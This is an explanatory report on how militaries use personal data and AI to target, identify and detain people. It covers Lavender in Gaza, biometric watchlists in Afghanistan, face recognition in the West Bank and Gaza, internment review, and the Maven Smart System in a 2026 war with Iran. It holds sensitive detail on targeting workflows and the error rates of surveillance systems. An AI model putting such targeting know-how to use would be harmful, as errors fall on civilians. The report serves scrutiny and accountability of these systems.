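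An officer can listen to a voice and tell within 20 seconds whether it is a man's. This test was of some use because the armed wings have no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. An officer might also notice that a photograph shows a child, or that two records give different names. But 20 seconds is too short to find out whether a man shares his name with a fighter, left Hamas years ago, or talks to its members because he is a policeman. It is also too short to find out who else is in the house.

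If half of the 3,700 were women, the voice check would remove 1,850 people and leave 1,850 men. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a Hamas member had given his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man. All of these men would pass the check. In an odds calculation like the one for SKYNET, a test that the right man and the wrong man pass equally often multiplies the odds by one, so it doesn't help tell them apart.

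Gathering better evidence does not have to take hours. A soldier told the Post that the military obtained real-time photographs of people in their homes and used face recognition to compare them with pictures of Hamas members. This could reveal that someone other than the suspect had the phone, but it could not show that the suspect was still active in the organisation, which worried some of the soldiers.

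### Why displacement breaks the signals

Human Rights Watch believes that the tool in the lecture used "positive unlabelled learning". With this method, the program has some confirmed examples of fighters and a large group of people whose status is unconfirmed. Some of that group are fighters too, so the program has to estimate how it divides into fighters and non-fighters. Human Rights Watch says the process relies largely on guesswork.

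The full set of characteristics Lavender uses is secret. Human Rights Watch took its examples from a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then head of Unit 8200, which describes a similar "target machine". The examples include sharing a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses. Three people familiar with Israel's systems later gave the Post much the same list for Lavender itself, which also included being named in Hamas files.

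Frequently changing phones is useful evidence that someone is a fighter only if it is more common among fighters than among other people. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30% of fighters and 3% of everyone else did so before the war. The habit would then multiply the odds that someone is a fighter by ten. On 13 October 2023 Israel ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza within 24 hours. Families moved repeatedly, and lost their phones or lent them to relatives. If the wartime figures were 60% of fighters and 50% of everyone else, the habit would multiply the odds by only 1.2. A program that still applied the old factor of ten would raise the scores of half the civilian population. Any program that learned from peacetime behaviour would need to be corrected for this change, and the army may have retrained Lavender during the war.

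Membership of a chat group can be misleading even when people have not been displaced. A group where neighbours tell each other where to find bread may include one militant, and the program may then raise every member's score. Human Rights Watch notes that such behaviour need not be illegal or threatening.

Displacement also makes people harder to locate. The army's programs linked each man to a family house, and the officers told Abraham that these links became less reliable once most homes were damaged and almost everyone had moved. Human Rights Watch says that neither phone mast estimates nor handset GPS data is accurate enough on its own for a precise attack, and that a phone is an unreliable guide to its owner's location when people keep changing devices.

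The same data helped the army estimate how many civilians were still in an area. A soldier told the Post about a program used for a campaign against some 50 buildings in northern Gaza. It counted the phones connected to a nearby mast and divided the result by the number of people thought to live in the district. If this came to 25% or less, the building showed green, and a commander could decide whether to bomb it. In a district of 1,000 people where 600 remain, for example, 250 might be children without phones and 150 adults with flat batteries. The mast would then register 200 phones, and the program would show green at 20% although 60% of the people were still there. The soldier said that calling residents would have been slower but more accurate.

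### The rules that commanders loosened

The Post spoke to more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. Two said that analysts had needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, and that the army cut this to one when the war began. In some cases poorly trained soldiers attacked people without corroboration. Another person said that at certain times soldiers only had to confirm that the target was male, which supports the most damaging detail in Abraham's account.

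The Post points to causes besides the software. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the military, told the paper that in 2014 the army accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimonies, said that in the Gaza war the army accepted about 15 for a low-level militant. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies AI in war, blamed the combination of looser limits, faster targeting and doubtful accuracy.

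The dates support giving the limits considerable weight. Kingsley (2024), in the New York Times article *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, reported that military leaders loosened the rules at 1 p.m. on 7 October with an order that let officers endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike. Lavender's lists received general approval about two weeks later. Under the order, a strike on a correctly identified junior member could still kill his whole family. But without software, the army would have had far fewer junior members to target under it.

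Political pressure added to the demand for targets. In a +972 Magazine commentary, *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting two days into the war. The chief of staff reported 1,500 targets struck, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. The army did not have that many approved targets. Ben Daniel argues that the law examines attacks one at a time, so the signature on each strike is little guide to a campaign whose targets officers approve in seconds. By February 2026 Gaza's health ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths in the war as a whole, but no public count separates out the people who died because of Lavender.

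In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. According to News' *Oscar-winning directors NAZA reveals secret Israeli military systems behind Gaza killings* (2026), 24 Israeli insiders appear in it anonymously. Some describe hacking the phones of people marked for attack and listening to them talk to their wives and children, sometimes until shortly before the strike. If so, the officers in those cases had plenty of time to check and knew the family was at home. A longer check would not have saved them, because the rules allowed the strike even with the family there.

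The Times of Israel's *NAZA's claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* objects that the film-makers gave the military no chance to respond and independently verified little. It adds that the 24 testimonies cover different subjects, so they do not all corroborate one another. The Guardian, which produced the film, replied in a statement quoted in Arab News' *‘NAZA’ team spoke to more than 100 sources for film* that the team had drawn on more than 100 sources and on leaked classified documents. Because the film builds on Abraham's earlier work, it supports the Lavender story less strongly than the Post's reporting does. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, judged that the military had used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but warned that outsiders cannot fully test the claims without access to the systems.

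The Guardian has also reported that Israeli military intelligence was developing a language model from a huge store of intercepted Palestinian communications. *"الغارديان" يكشف شهادات إسرائيلية عن أنظمة الذكاء الاصطناعي والاستهداف في غزة*, a summary of the Guardian's work in the Palestinian newspaper Felesteen, says the model was meant to strengthen surveillance and intelligence. Such a model could answer an analyst's questions about a person in fluent prose, which may be harder to doubt than a bare score. The military's earlier language software had trouble with Arabic slang. Hamas members often said "batikh" (watermelon) to mean a bomb, and the software could not distinguish this from talk about fruit. An analyst could catch such a mistake by reading the original conversation, if the model links to it and the analyst knows the slang. The Post reports that Unit 8200 had been cutting its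 Arabic specialists.

### Evaluating, overriding and halting in practice

Israel has not joined Additional Protocol I, but customary rules also require an attacker to take feasible precautions, and the military says that it follows them. The duty to verify a target does not demand certainty, so a commander could argue that 90% accuracy was enough against an enemy hiding among civilians. But that figure is an average over a list. It is weak evidence about a man just above the threshold whose only suspicious acts were to change his phone and flee his home. His status is in real doubt, and in such cases the law presumes that a person is a civilian. Human Rights Watch argues that scoring everyone in Gaza reverses this presumption. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German site netzpolitik, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis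 that finds Lavender in breach of humanitarian law. If the reports about the checks are accurate, the case for a breach is strongest on verification. The army had required two human sources until the war began, and some analysts still spent hours on a target, so more than a voice check was evidently feasible.

Analysts formally had the power to evaluate, but in practice evaluation took anywhere from a few seconds to five hours, and many junior members seem to have had almost no such power. A former official told the Post that intelligence reports did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source, so senior commanders could not know which ones needed a closer look.

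Officers could override the program by removing a woman from the list or rejecting a house with too many people in it. They had no duty to look for other errors, and little to gain from finding one. As one officer told Abraham, after an averted attack "you immediately move on to the next target". Officers also used their discretion to add people to the tracking programs. One added about 1,200 on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

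The army could halt a single strike only if someone noticed that circumstances had changed. Abraham reports that the army sometimes bombed a house when the target was not inside, because officers had not verified his presence in real time. Mistakes found afterwards could have led the army to correct or suspend the program, but IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean policy institute, mentions a lack of assessments after operations among the concerns about these systems.

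Senior commanders could and did halt the practice as a whole. B. said that when they cut the limit on civilian deaths from 15 to five after the first week, officers could no longer bomb a junior member whose whole family was at home. The commanders later raised the limit. By April 2024 the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets for attack in their homes. The officers attributed this to American pressure, the cost of bombs and the lack of intact houses, and none mentioned the 10% error rate.

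## Identifying and detaining people by face and fingerprint

Armies also use personal data to decide whom to stop, question and detain. They often use biometric software, which compares a face, fingerprints or an iris with stored records to identify someone. Soldiers then act on what the records contain about that person. Both the comparison and the records can be wrong, and a check that catches an error in the comparison may miss an error in the records.

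### How a one-to-many search works

Suppose a camera at the checkpoint photographs the delivery driver. The software converts the picture into a template, a set of numbers that represents his face. It compares this template with the template of each person on a watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score. Engineers call this a one-to-many search. Unlocking a phone takes only a one-to-one comparison between the user's face and the owner's.

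Two photographs of the same man never produce identical templates, because the light, the angle and his age differ, and photographs of two brothers may produce similar ones. The people who run the system therefore choose a threshold, and the software reports a match when the similarity score between two templates exceeds it. With a higher threshold, soldiers stop fewer people by mistake but miss more of the people they are looking for.

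The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software for two kinds of error. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who aren't on the watchlist that return a match anyway, and the false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people who are on it that fail to return them (NIST, 2021). NIST also distinguishes identification from investigation. In identification, the threshold is above zero, so the software returns only faces that score high enough. In investigation, the threshold is zero, so the software returns a list of the most similar faces, however poor the resemblance. If the right person isn't on the watchlist, the examiner has to reject every candidate, which is hard for someone who expects to find a match.

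As with SKYNET, a very low error rate can still produce many false alerts. Suppose the watchlist holds 100,000 people and the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. Each search then produces

100,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.1 false matches

If 5,000 people pass the checkpoint in a day, the soldiers receive about 500 false alerts. If ten of those people are wanted and the software recognises nine of them, fewer than 2% of the day's alerts are correct.

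The operators could raise the threshold until the false match rate falls to one in ten million. About 50 false alerts would remain, but the software might recognise only seven of the ten wanted people. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the soldiers do after an alert. An army might accept many false alerts if soldiers only check the driver's identity card a second time, which delays the driver by a minute, but it should accept far fewer if they detain everyone the software flags.

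The size of the list matters as much as the threshold. At the original rate of one in a million, the results would be:

| People or photographs searched | False matches per search | False matches in 5,000 searches |
|---|---|---|
| 33,000 (the American watchlist for Afghanistan) | 0.033 | 165 |
| 100,000 (the example) | 0.1 | 500 |
| 3.5 million (photographs Israel's military uploaded to Amazon) | 3.5 | 17,500 |
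| 1 billion (a large collection from social media) | 1,000 | 5 million |

These are illustrations, since real systems have different error rates and their operators adjust the threshold to suit the list. But searching a billion photographs requires either a far stricter threshold or an examiner who looks at only the best few candidates.

Fingerprint searches can be much more accurate. In a NIST test reported by the trade publication Biometric Update, software from Idemia Public Security searched 1.6 million fingerprint images and missed 0.03% of the people it should have found, with at most one false alarm per 1,000 searches. At the checkpoint, that would mean no more than five false alarms a day. A patrol taking prints from dusty hands by the roadside is unlikely to match this result.

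If the watchlist includes the wanted man's fingerprints, a soldier can also easily check a face match by comparing the driver's prints with that one record. If one stranger in 10,000 passed this comparison, the 500 false alerts a day would fall to about one every 20 days. The check works so well because people who look alike are no more likely than other people to have similar fingerprints. However, it cannot show whether the wanted man belongs on the list. If an informer had named the driver out of spite, matching fingerprints would only make the soldiers more certain that they had the right person.

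### American watchlists in Iraq and Afghanistan

From 2004 to 2011, American forces recorded the biometrics of more than 1.1 million people in Afghanistan, according to *Defense Biometrics* (2012), an audit by the US Congress's Government Accountability Office. Soldiers used more than 7,000 devices to take fingerprints, iris scans and photographs at checkpoints, at base gates and on patrol. They identified about 3,000 known enemy combatants this way, about one for every 370 people recorded.

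The records were most useful when they linked a person to physical evidence. In one case GAO describes, soldiers recorded a man's biometrics in March 2009. Two years later, examiners matched his record to fingerprints on a piece of evidence. In November 2011 he gave his biometrics again when American forces hired him as a local employee, and the database linked him to those fingerprints. Such a match shows that he touched the object, but someone still has to find out when and why.

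The army's National Ground Intelligence Center (NGIC) had built the watchlist in 2006 for soldiers who needed to make "hold and release" decisions on the spot. The Afghanistan part listed more than 33,000 people at five levels. Depending on the level, the response was to detain the person, question him, refuse him entry to bases, bar him from training or employment, or track his activities. Much of the judgement about him had therefore been made before the soldier met him.

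The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Support to Other Agencies' Requests for Screening* (2023) gives "suspicious activity" and "circumstantial factors" among the grounds for listing someone. NGIC officials told the inspectors that American forces in Afghanistan had used a lower threshold of evidence than usual for that judgement, to be on the safe side. This threshold is separate from the one in the matching software. Lowering it adds names to the list, and each extra name increases the chance of a false match for everyone else.

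GAO found that about 4,000 sets of biometrics had become separated from the identities they belonged to, and 1,800 were still separated in October 2011. Officials could not say who was responsible for keeping the data complete and accurate on the way to the central database in West Virginia. Commanders had sent vehicle drivers to biometrics courses although military police were more likely to need them, and in one instance the Marines chose musicians without this training for biometric missions. GAO's earlier audit, *Defense Management* (2008), had found guidance on what to collect from detainees and from people entering bases in Iraq, but none for encounters in the field, where commanders decided for themselves. In 2012 GAO worried mainly that fighters would escape detection, and none of these figures would include an Afghan whom soldiers wrongly held.

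The 2021 evacuation from Kabul forced NGIC to reconsider many entries at once. Its analysts removed some Afghans whose listed offences were non-violent, such as fraud, and others who had failed a credibility test but later passed an interview. Neither reason appeared in NGIC's written rules. Of the 92 removal records the inspectors examined, 20 cited a regulation meant for Americans. The senior analyst who had to approve removals could not look at them all because there were too many.

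The inspectors concluded that NGIC might have removed people who should have stayed on the list, and recommended that NGIC restore anyone whose removal it could not justify. NGIC replied that it had checked about a quarter of the removals and found them justified. The evaluation had begun with two senators' concerns about a whistleblower's allegations, and the inspectors did not set out to find people who should never have been listed. Such scrutiny gives an analyst a reason to leave a doubtful name on the list. Political interest continued into January 2026, when Roark (2026), who had signed the evaluation, told a Senate hearing that the office had issued 21 reports on the Pentagon's support for displaced Afghans.

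Amu TV, an Afghan broadcaster, reported on a June 2025 Justice Department audit that covered more than 90,000 Afghans. The FBI and its partners confirmed that 55 of them matched another American list, the government's terrorism watchlist. By July 2024 only nine were still on it. Investigators had removed some of the others after looking into their cases, so even a confirmed match was sometimes only a reason to investigate.

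### Face recognition in the West Bank

Israeli soldiers in the West Bank use a phone app called Blue Wolf to photograph Palestinians and check their faces against a military database. The app then displays a colour. Red means arrest, yellow means hold the person and consult superiors, and green means no action, according to *Armata Israelului a creat un sistem de recunoaştere facială a palestinienilor*, the Romanian outlet Stiripesurse.ro's version of an AFP report. Ori Givati of Breaking the Silence told AFP that soldiers competed to take photographs and even received rewards. Only yellow brings in another person's judgement, and a soldier who sees red has no obvious reason to question the instruction to arrest.

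Fixed cameras at checkpoints in Hebron feed a system called Red Wolf, which Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* revealed in 2023. Red Wolf uses the same three colours. The Seattle Times' *Facial recognition powers ‘automated apartheid’ in Israel, report says* reports that when the software cannot identify someone, soldiers enter that person's details into the database.

In an ordinary watchlist search, an innocent person whose face isn't matched walks through unharmed, but in Hebron a missed match can cause harm. A resident called Eyad told Amnesty International that soldiers can say a person's name is not in the database and refuse to let them through to their own house. When an army expects to recognise everyone, anyone it fails to recognise looks suspicious. Raising the match threshold to prevent false arrests would then leave more residents stuck at the turnstile.

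Israel's military says it carries out necessary security operations and makes significant efforts to limit the harm to Palestinians' daily lives, but it refuses to discuss the technology. By the time of the Seattle Times article, Palestinian attackers had killed 19 Israelis that year. An Israeli settler in Hebron told TRT World, in *Occupied West Bank Palestinians 'exhausted' by intense Israeli surveillance*, that the cameras helped residents like him feel safe. But Amnesty found that the systems in Hebron and East Jerusalem focus almost entirely on Palestinians, so their errors also fall mainly on Palestinians.

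### Gaza and the detention of Mosab Abu Toha

After October 2023 the Israeli military introduced face recognition in Gaza, at first to look for Israeli hostages. *Israel Deploys Expansive Facial Recognition Program in Gaza* (Frenkel, 2024), a New York Times investigation, describes cameras at checkpoints on the roads people used to flee the fighting. The military used software from the Israeli company Corsight, but it worked poorly on grainy footage and partly hidden faces. Officers supplemented it with the consumer service Google Photos, uploading pictures of known people and searching for similar faces. One officer said the technology had sometimes wrongly flagged civilians as wanted Hamas militants, but gave no error rate.

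On 19 November 2023 the Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha walked through one of these checkpoints with his family, carrying his three-year-old son. Soldiers told him to step out of the crowd. He had shown no identification, but half an hour later they called him by his full legal name, blindfolded him and took him away. He said they beat and interrogated him. They released him after 54 hours, according to CPJ's *Mosab Abu Toha*. He said soldiers told him his interrogation had been a "mistake".

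The software had identified the right man, but intelligence officers told Frenkel that someone in his home town had named him as a Hamas operative and that his file contained no specific intelligence to explain the connection to Hamas. The military had been asking Palestinian prisoners to name people they believed belonged to Hamas, and then searching for those people. Prisoners under interrogation may name a neighbour for many reasons. In its public explanation, the army said it had intelligence about contacts between several civilians and terrorist organisations in Gaza.

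A second soldier who compared the photographs would also have identified the man as Abu Toha, so a rule requiring two people to confirm a match, like one in European Union law, would not have helped him. Someone who opened the file could have noticed within a minute that it held an accusation and no evidence. A search for his name would have turned up his essays in The New Yorker and The New York Times. The essays would not have proved that he had no link to Hamas, but they were independent of the accusation, and the soldiers could have used them to find editors who knew him. He credits his release to a campaign by journalists at those and other publications.

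Abu Toha was one of hundreds of Palestinians whom the programme picked out. It is not known how many of them the software misidentified and how many it correctly matched to a list that wrongly included them. The distinction matters for repairing such a system, because better cameras would reduce misidentification but would not have helped Abu Toha, who was wrongly listed but correctly identified.

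An article for the Lieber Institute cites a United Nations report of 23 November 2023 that displaced Palestinians had to show their identity cards and undergo what appeared to be a face scan. They had little chance to avoid the cameras, because the alternative was to stay where the fighting was.

In November 2026, the Guardian reported from leaked documents that the military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud in early 2024, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition* (2026). The military planned to analyse them with Rekognition, Amazon's image recognition service. The photographs came from a department called Rolling Stone, whose system also records family ties, property, work permits and checkpoint crossings. UA.News' *Israel uploaded 3.5 million photos to Amazon for facial recognition* says that Rolling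 Stone had collected millions of identity-card photographs and that soldiers' apps such as Blue Wolf regularly used them.

A collection that large includes ordinary residents as well as suspects. Searching it identifies a person, and the military then has to decide from its other records whether to detain them. The leaked documents do not show what threshold the military used or whether anyone reviewed the matches, and they do not link Rekognition to any particular arrest, as International Business Times UK's *Israeli Military Uploaded 3.5 Million Photos of Palestinians to Amazon* points out. Amazon said it had no "visibility" into what customers do on its cloud, so it would have difficulty noticing a dangerous setting. The military declined to comment.

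### Clearview AI in Ukraine

Ukraine uses face recognition without a register of the people it is looking for. Clearview AI, an American company, searches photographs it copied from social media. Privacy International's *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) describes how Ukrainian authorities use Clearview to identify Russian soldiers and other people by linking battlefield photographs to online profiles.

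The result is a profile that an examiner can study. A man's photographs may show him in uniform, his friends may belong to the same regiment, and his home town may match a document from the battlefield. These details are better evidence than a similarity score, and some of them are independent of his face. But people also create profiles with false names or other people's pictures, and a correct face match then leads to the wrong person.

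No error rate from the battlefield appears to be public. In Israel, Corsight's software could not always identify people killed on 7 October whose faces were injured. The consequences of a mistake depend on the use. If an examiner wrongly identifies a dead soldier, a family may receive false news. A man wrongly identified at a checkpoint may be detained, and may not know that the evidence against him is a stranger's holiday photograph.

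### What the time after an arrest is good for

Detentions and strikes can start from similar data, but only a detention leaves time to correct a mistake. Defense Daily, reporting on a 2017 GAO audit, wrote that biometric and forensic tools had helped American forces capture or kill 1,700 enemy combatants since 2008 and keep 92,000 "adversaries" out of bases.

The time after an arrest is useful only if someone uses it to look for evidence. In the checkpoint example, checking each of the 500 daily false alerts for half an hour would take 250 hours a day, the work of 31 people on eight-hour shifts. If soldiers instead held everyone for 54 hours, as they held Abu Toha, about 1,125 wrongly matched people would be in custody at any moment.

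A slow identity check can itself be unjust to the person being held. In Afghanistan, handheld devices could search a stored copy of the watchlist on the spot, but searching the full database meant sending data to West Virginia. Finding a match and returning the result took 22 minutes on average, but getting the data there could take anything from less than a day to 15 days or more, although the system's designers had specified four hours. A unit that waited for the result before releasing someone could have held an innocent man for two weeks.

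### When a state may intern a civilian

Internment means locking someone up for security reasons without a criminal trial. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 limits when a state may intern civilians of another nationality who are in its power, and the rules depend on where they are.

- **On the state's own territory**, Article 42 permits internment only if the state's security makes it "absolutely necessary". Under Article 43, the internee is entitled to have a court or administrative board reconsider the decision as soon as possible. If the internment continues, the court or board must look at the case again at least twice a year, with a view to changing the decision in the internee's favour if circumstances permit.
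- **In occupied territory**, Article 78 permits internment for "imperative reasons of security". The internee has a right of appeal, which the occupying power must decide with the least possible delay. If the appeal fails, a competent body must review the case periodically, if possible every six months.

A biometric match alone cannot meet either standard, because it establishes only who the person is. Hackett and Comninos, who work on detention for the ICRC, stress in a November 2025 post on its law and policy blog that a human must decide each case individually. Being on a list of 33,000 people is not an individual reason to detain someone, though the evidence for listing them may be.

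These articles cover occupations and wars between states. Hackett and Comninos note that some detention rules differ significantly in conflicts with armed groups. The treaties set out no comparable procedure for interning people in those conflicts. In any conflict, a review every six months comes too late for people detained briefly, such as Abu Toha, who needed someone to read his file on the first day.

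### What a risk score could do to the review

A review board has to judge what an internee would do if released, and software could give it a prediction. Suppose 50 of a board's 1,000 internees would take part in an attack. A program rates 40 of these 50 as high risk, but it also rates 190 of the 950 who would harm nobody as high risk.

The score could help people get out sooner. Only ten of the 770 internees with a low score, or 1.3%, would attack anyone. The board could hear these cases first and ask the detaining officers for specific evidence against each person. Software might also search the files for internees whose only accuser has withdrawn the accusation. Hackett and Comninos accept that predictive analytics can support human decisions and that AI may be more consistent than people, but they reject the idea that it is impartial by nature.

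Of the 230 people with a high score, 190 (83%) would harm nobody. A board that kept all 230 would be interning most of them because they resembled dangerous people. The board must legally decide whether it is necessary to hold each individual, but the score describes a group to which that person belongs.

A score can also make the second review repeat the first. Suppose the program rated the driver as dangerous because of his short stops, his age and his calls to two suspects. He spends the next six months in a camp, and none of those facts changes. The program returns the same score, and a busy board may take it as fresh confirmation. A real review would check what could have changed, such as whether the armed group still operates in the town, what the baker who employed him says, or whether the two suspects turned out to be customers.

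Armies may want to adapt the risk-scoring programs that some criminal courts use in decisions about bail or parole. Ashley Deeks, an American law professor who has written about predictive algorithms in military detention, warned of a "portability trap", in which a tool built for one social or legal setting distorts decisions in another. A bail program can be trained on records of which released defendants were arrested again. Armies have few such records and cannot observe what detainees would have done if released. A program trained on past internment decisions would identify the kinds of people officers suspected, whether or not they were dangerous.

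Hackett and Comninos suggest "shadow testing", in which the software processes real cases but the people deciding them don't see its output. Experts then compare the results and may adjust or discard the tool. Hackett and Comninos argue that this avoids any risk of violating the rights of the people involved. That is slightly overstated, because the test still uses those people's personal data. The test would at least show how often the software's score differed from a careful board's decision, but not which was right about the people who stayed in custody. Hackett and Comninos also want lawyers to review a tool again whenever an army uses it for a different purpose or in a different place or kind of conflict.

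### Whether the detainee can see and contest the data

An internee can challenge a decision only if he knows the reasons for it. Article 75 of Additional Protocol I requires the authorities to tell detainees the reasons promptly, in a language they understand. The legal scholar Jelena Pejic, whom Hackett and Comninos quote, argues that the information must be detailed enough for the person to take immediate steps to challenge the detention. If the authorities tell a driver that he made 40 short stops in a week, he can explain that he delivers bread, but he can't rebut a score of 80 out of 100 without knowing what it was based on.

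A detainee may not learn why he was held, because the software may be so opaque that even the officers don't know how it reached its result, and because they may withhold what they do know for security reasons. Hackett and Comninos call this combination a "double black-box" effect, and conclude that a system which cannot give internees meaningful reasons is unlikely to be lawful. Some secrecy is legitimate, since naming an informer can get them killed. But if anyone had recorded what Abu Toha had supposedly done, the army could still have told him.

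Officers who match a person to a military watchlist sometimes cannot see why that person is listed. When officers of the US Department of Homeland Security found a match, their system displayed one of three labels, such as "DoD Detainee", but did not automatically include the intelligence behind the entry. They had to request it from the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center (NGIC), and without it they could assess the match but not the grounds for the listing. During the evacuation from Kabul, officers obtained access to NGIC's database and could look up the intelligence themselves.

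NGIC's rules allow it to remove someone if the original information proves wrong. The DoD Office of Inspector General describes removal as a process between agencies. A request must explain why the grounds for listing no longer apply, and NGIC tries to get the agreement of whoever nominated the person. An Afghan labourer whom guards turn away at a base gate could hardly start that process. Americans have more protection, because NGIC must review the information it keeps on them every 180 days and purge it if it no longer serves an intelligence mission.

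When a person is removed from the watchlist, their biometrics and biography stay in the underlying databases. More than 50 partner countries may check the people they encounter against the watchlist, so an error can spread widely before anyone corrects it. In a separate audit, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2023) found that some of the military's biometric devices could not encrypt their data, and that no policy required proof that a device had been wiped before disposal.

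Old accusations can therefore outlast an acquittal. A rights defender in East Jerusalem, using the pseudonym Adel, told TRT World that many pages of data appeared on a soldier's tablet at a checkpoint, and that the soldiers brought up an arrest from several years earlier even though the courts had already cleared him.

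## Targeting at high speed: the Maven Smart System in the 2026 Iran war

Checks before a strike came under great time pressure when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, using the Maven Smart System, software that brings intelligence together on one screen and helps staff choose targets and weapons. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven.

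### From sensor to strike on one screen

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Google worked on the project but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data analysis company Palantir became the main contractor. The Maven Smart System platform grew out of this work.

Maven combines data that used to be spread across many programs. By 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had connected it to 179 sources. Staff had previously worked with eight or nine systems, and sometimes with printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said people spent 97% of their time gathering the data and 3% analysing it.

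Image recognition models search satellite pictures and live drone video for objects such as vehicles, and Maven draws a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst can confirm or correct the label. If the analyst selects the object for attack, an algorithm ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could strike it, and the analyst can compare them by time, distance and fuel. A user can then order the strike and watch the result without leaving the program. Staff can also load sites that intelligence agencies identified years earlier, and Maven helps them decide which to hit first.

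Maven has also used Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, although a dispute with the Pentagon has put its continued use in doubt. A language model lets staff ask questions in ordinary English. A former technology chief of the programme told the journalist Katrina Manson that such models can look for patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts interpret what an enemy intends. An anonymous official said that image recognition had made targeting ten times faster, and that language models had made it a further five times faster.

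The best-known measure of Maven's effect comes from exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a team of 20 people using Maven did what had required 2,000 in the Iraq war of 2003. The comparison measures how much labour the software saves, but not how often either team picked a wrong target. Many of the 2,000 presumably moved data between systems, work that can be cut without reducing accuracy, but others would have looked at the targets and had a chance to object.

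Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that the eventual goal is to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If 20 people shared these equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

### What Maven holds about people

Much of what Maven displays concerns objects, such as missile launchers, ships and buildings. But CSIS says Maven can also combine signals intelligence and documents, and NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* (2026) lists intercepted enemy communications alongside drone footage and satellite imagery. An intercepted call is personal data if someone can work out who made it. So is a drone video that follows a man from a barracks to his home. Users can also upload their own documents, which may contain names, for a language model to analyse.

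*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) lists the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, among the targets struck with Maven's help on the first day of the war. Attacking a specific person requires data about where he is, but the US government has not said whether Maven held those data.

Public descriptions of Maven do not include a suspicion score for individuals like the one Lavender gave to people in Gaza. They also do not cover whether the system keeps files on named people, how long it stores intercepted calls, or whether an officer can see which source a recommendation came from. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* notes that Maven does not appear on Central Command's published fact sheets. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how it performed in the war, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026).

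*AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) reports that the Pentagon, when asked about civilian deaths from reportedly AI-assisted strikes in Iraq in 2024, said it could not determine whether AI had been used. If the reply was accurate, the Pentagon had no way to count the software's mistakes in those strikes or learn from them. Hehir works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for binding rules on autonomous weapons.

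### The campaign and the human approvals

American forces had hit more than 5,500 targets by 11 March, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) puts the total at more than 13,000 within 38 days, or about 340 a day. The pace settled at 300 to 500 a day after the first three weeks.

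Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a video on 11 March that AI tools could do in seconds what used to take hours or days. He also promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He didn't name the tools, so accounts of Maven's and Claude's part in the war come mainly from journalists and researchers. New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026) reported that Cooper repeated at a Pentagon briefing in April that humans were "always in the loop".

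The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that a target traditionally passes through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and the crew that launches the weapon. Maven now sits between the first intelligence and the later reviews. Staff used to spend hours preparing a list of proposed targets, including judging how well each one served the aims of the operation. Before the attack on Iran, Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes.

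An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence journal, calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision. That is the average interval between strikes, and it probably understates the time available on the first day, because staff had drawn up the list beforehand and several teams can review different targets at once. But Cooper's promise doesn't guarantee a careful review, because an officer who approves a target after ten seconds has still made the final decision. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that the time operators have to review the intelligence is "exceedingly small".

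### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The faulty data described a place rather than a person, but the strike shows what can happen when staff pass old information through a fast system.

The school stood on land that was once part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Los Angeles Times examined commercial satellite images and found that walls and separate entrances had divided the school from the base by 2017. A picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. Bloomberg reported that an American analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The site was still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility when it was entered into Maven, and Maven recommended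 it as a target for the first day.

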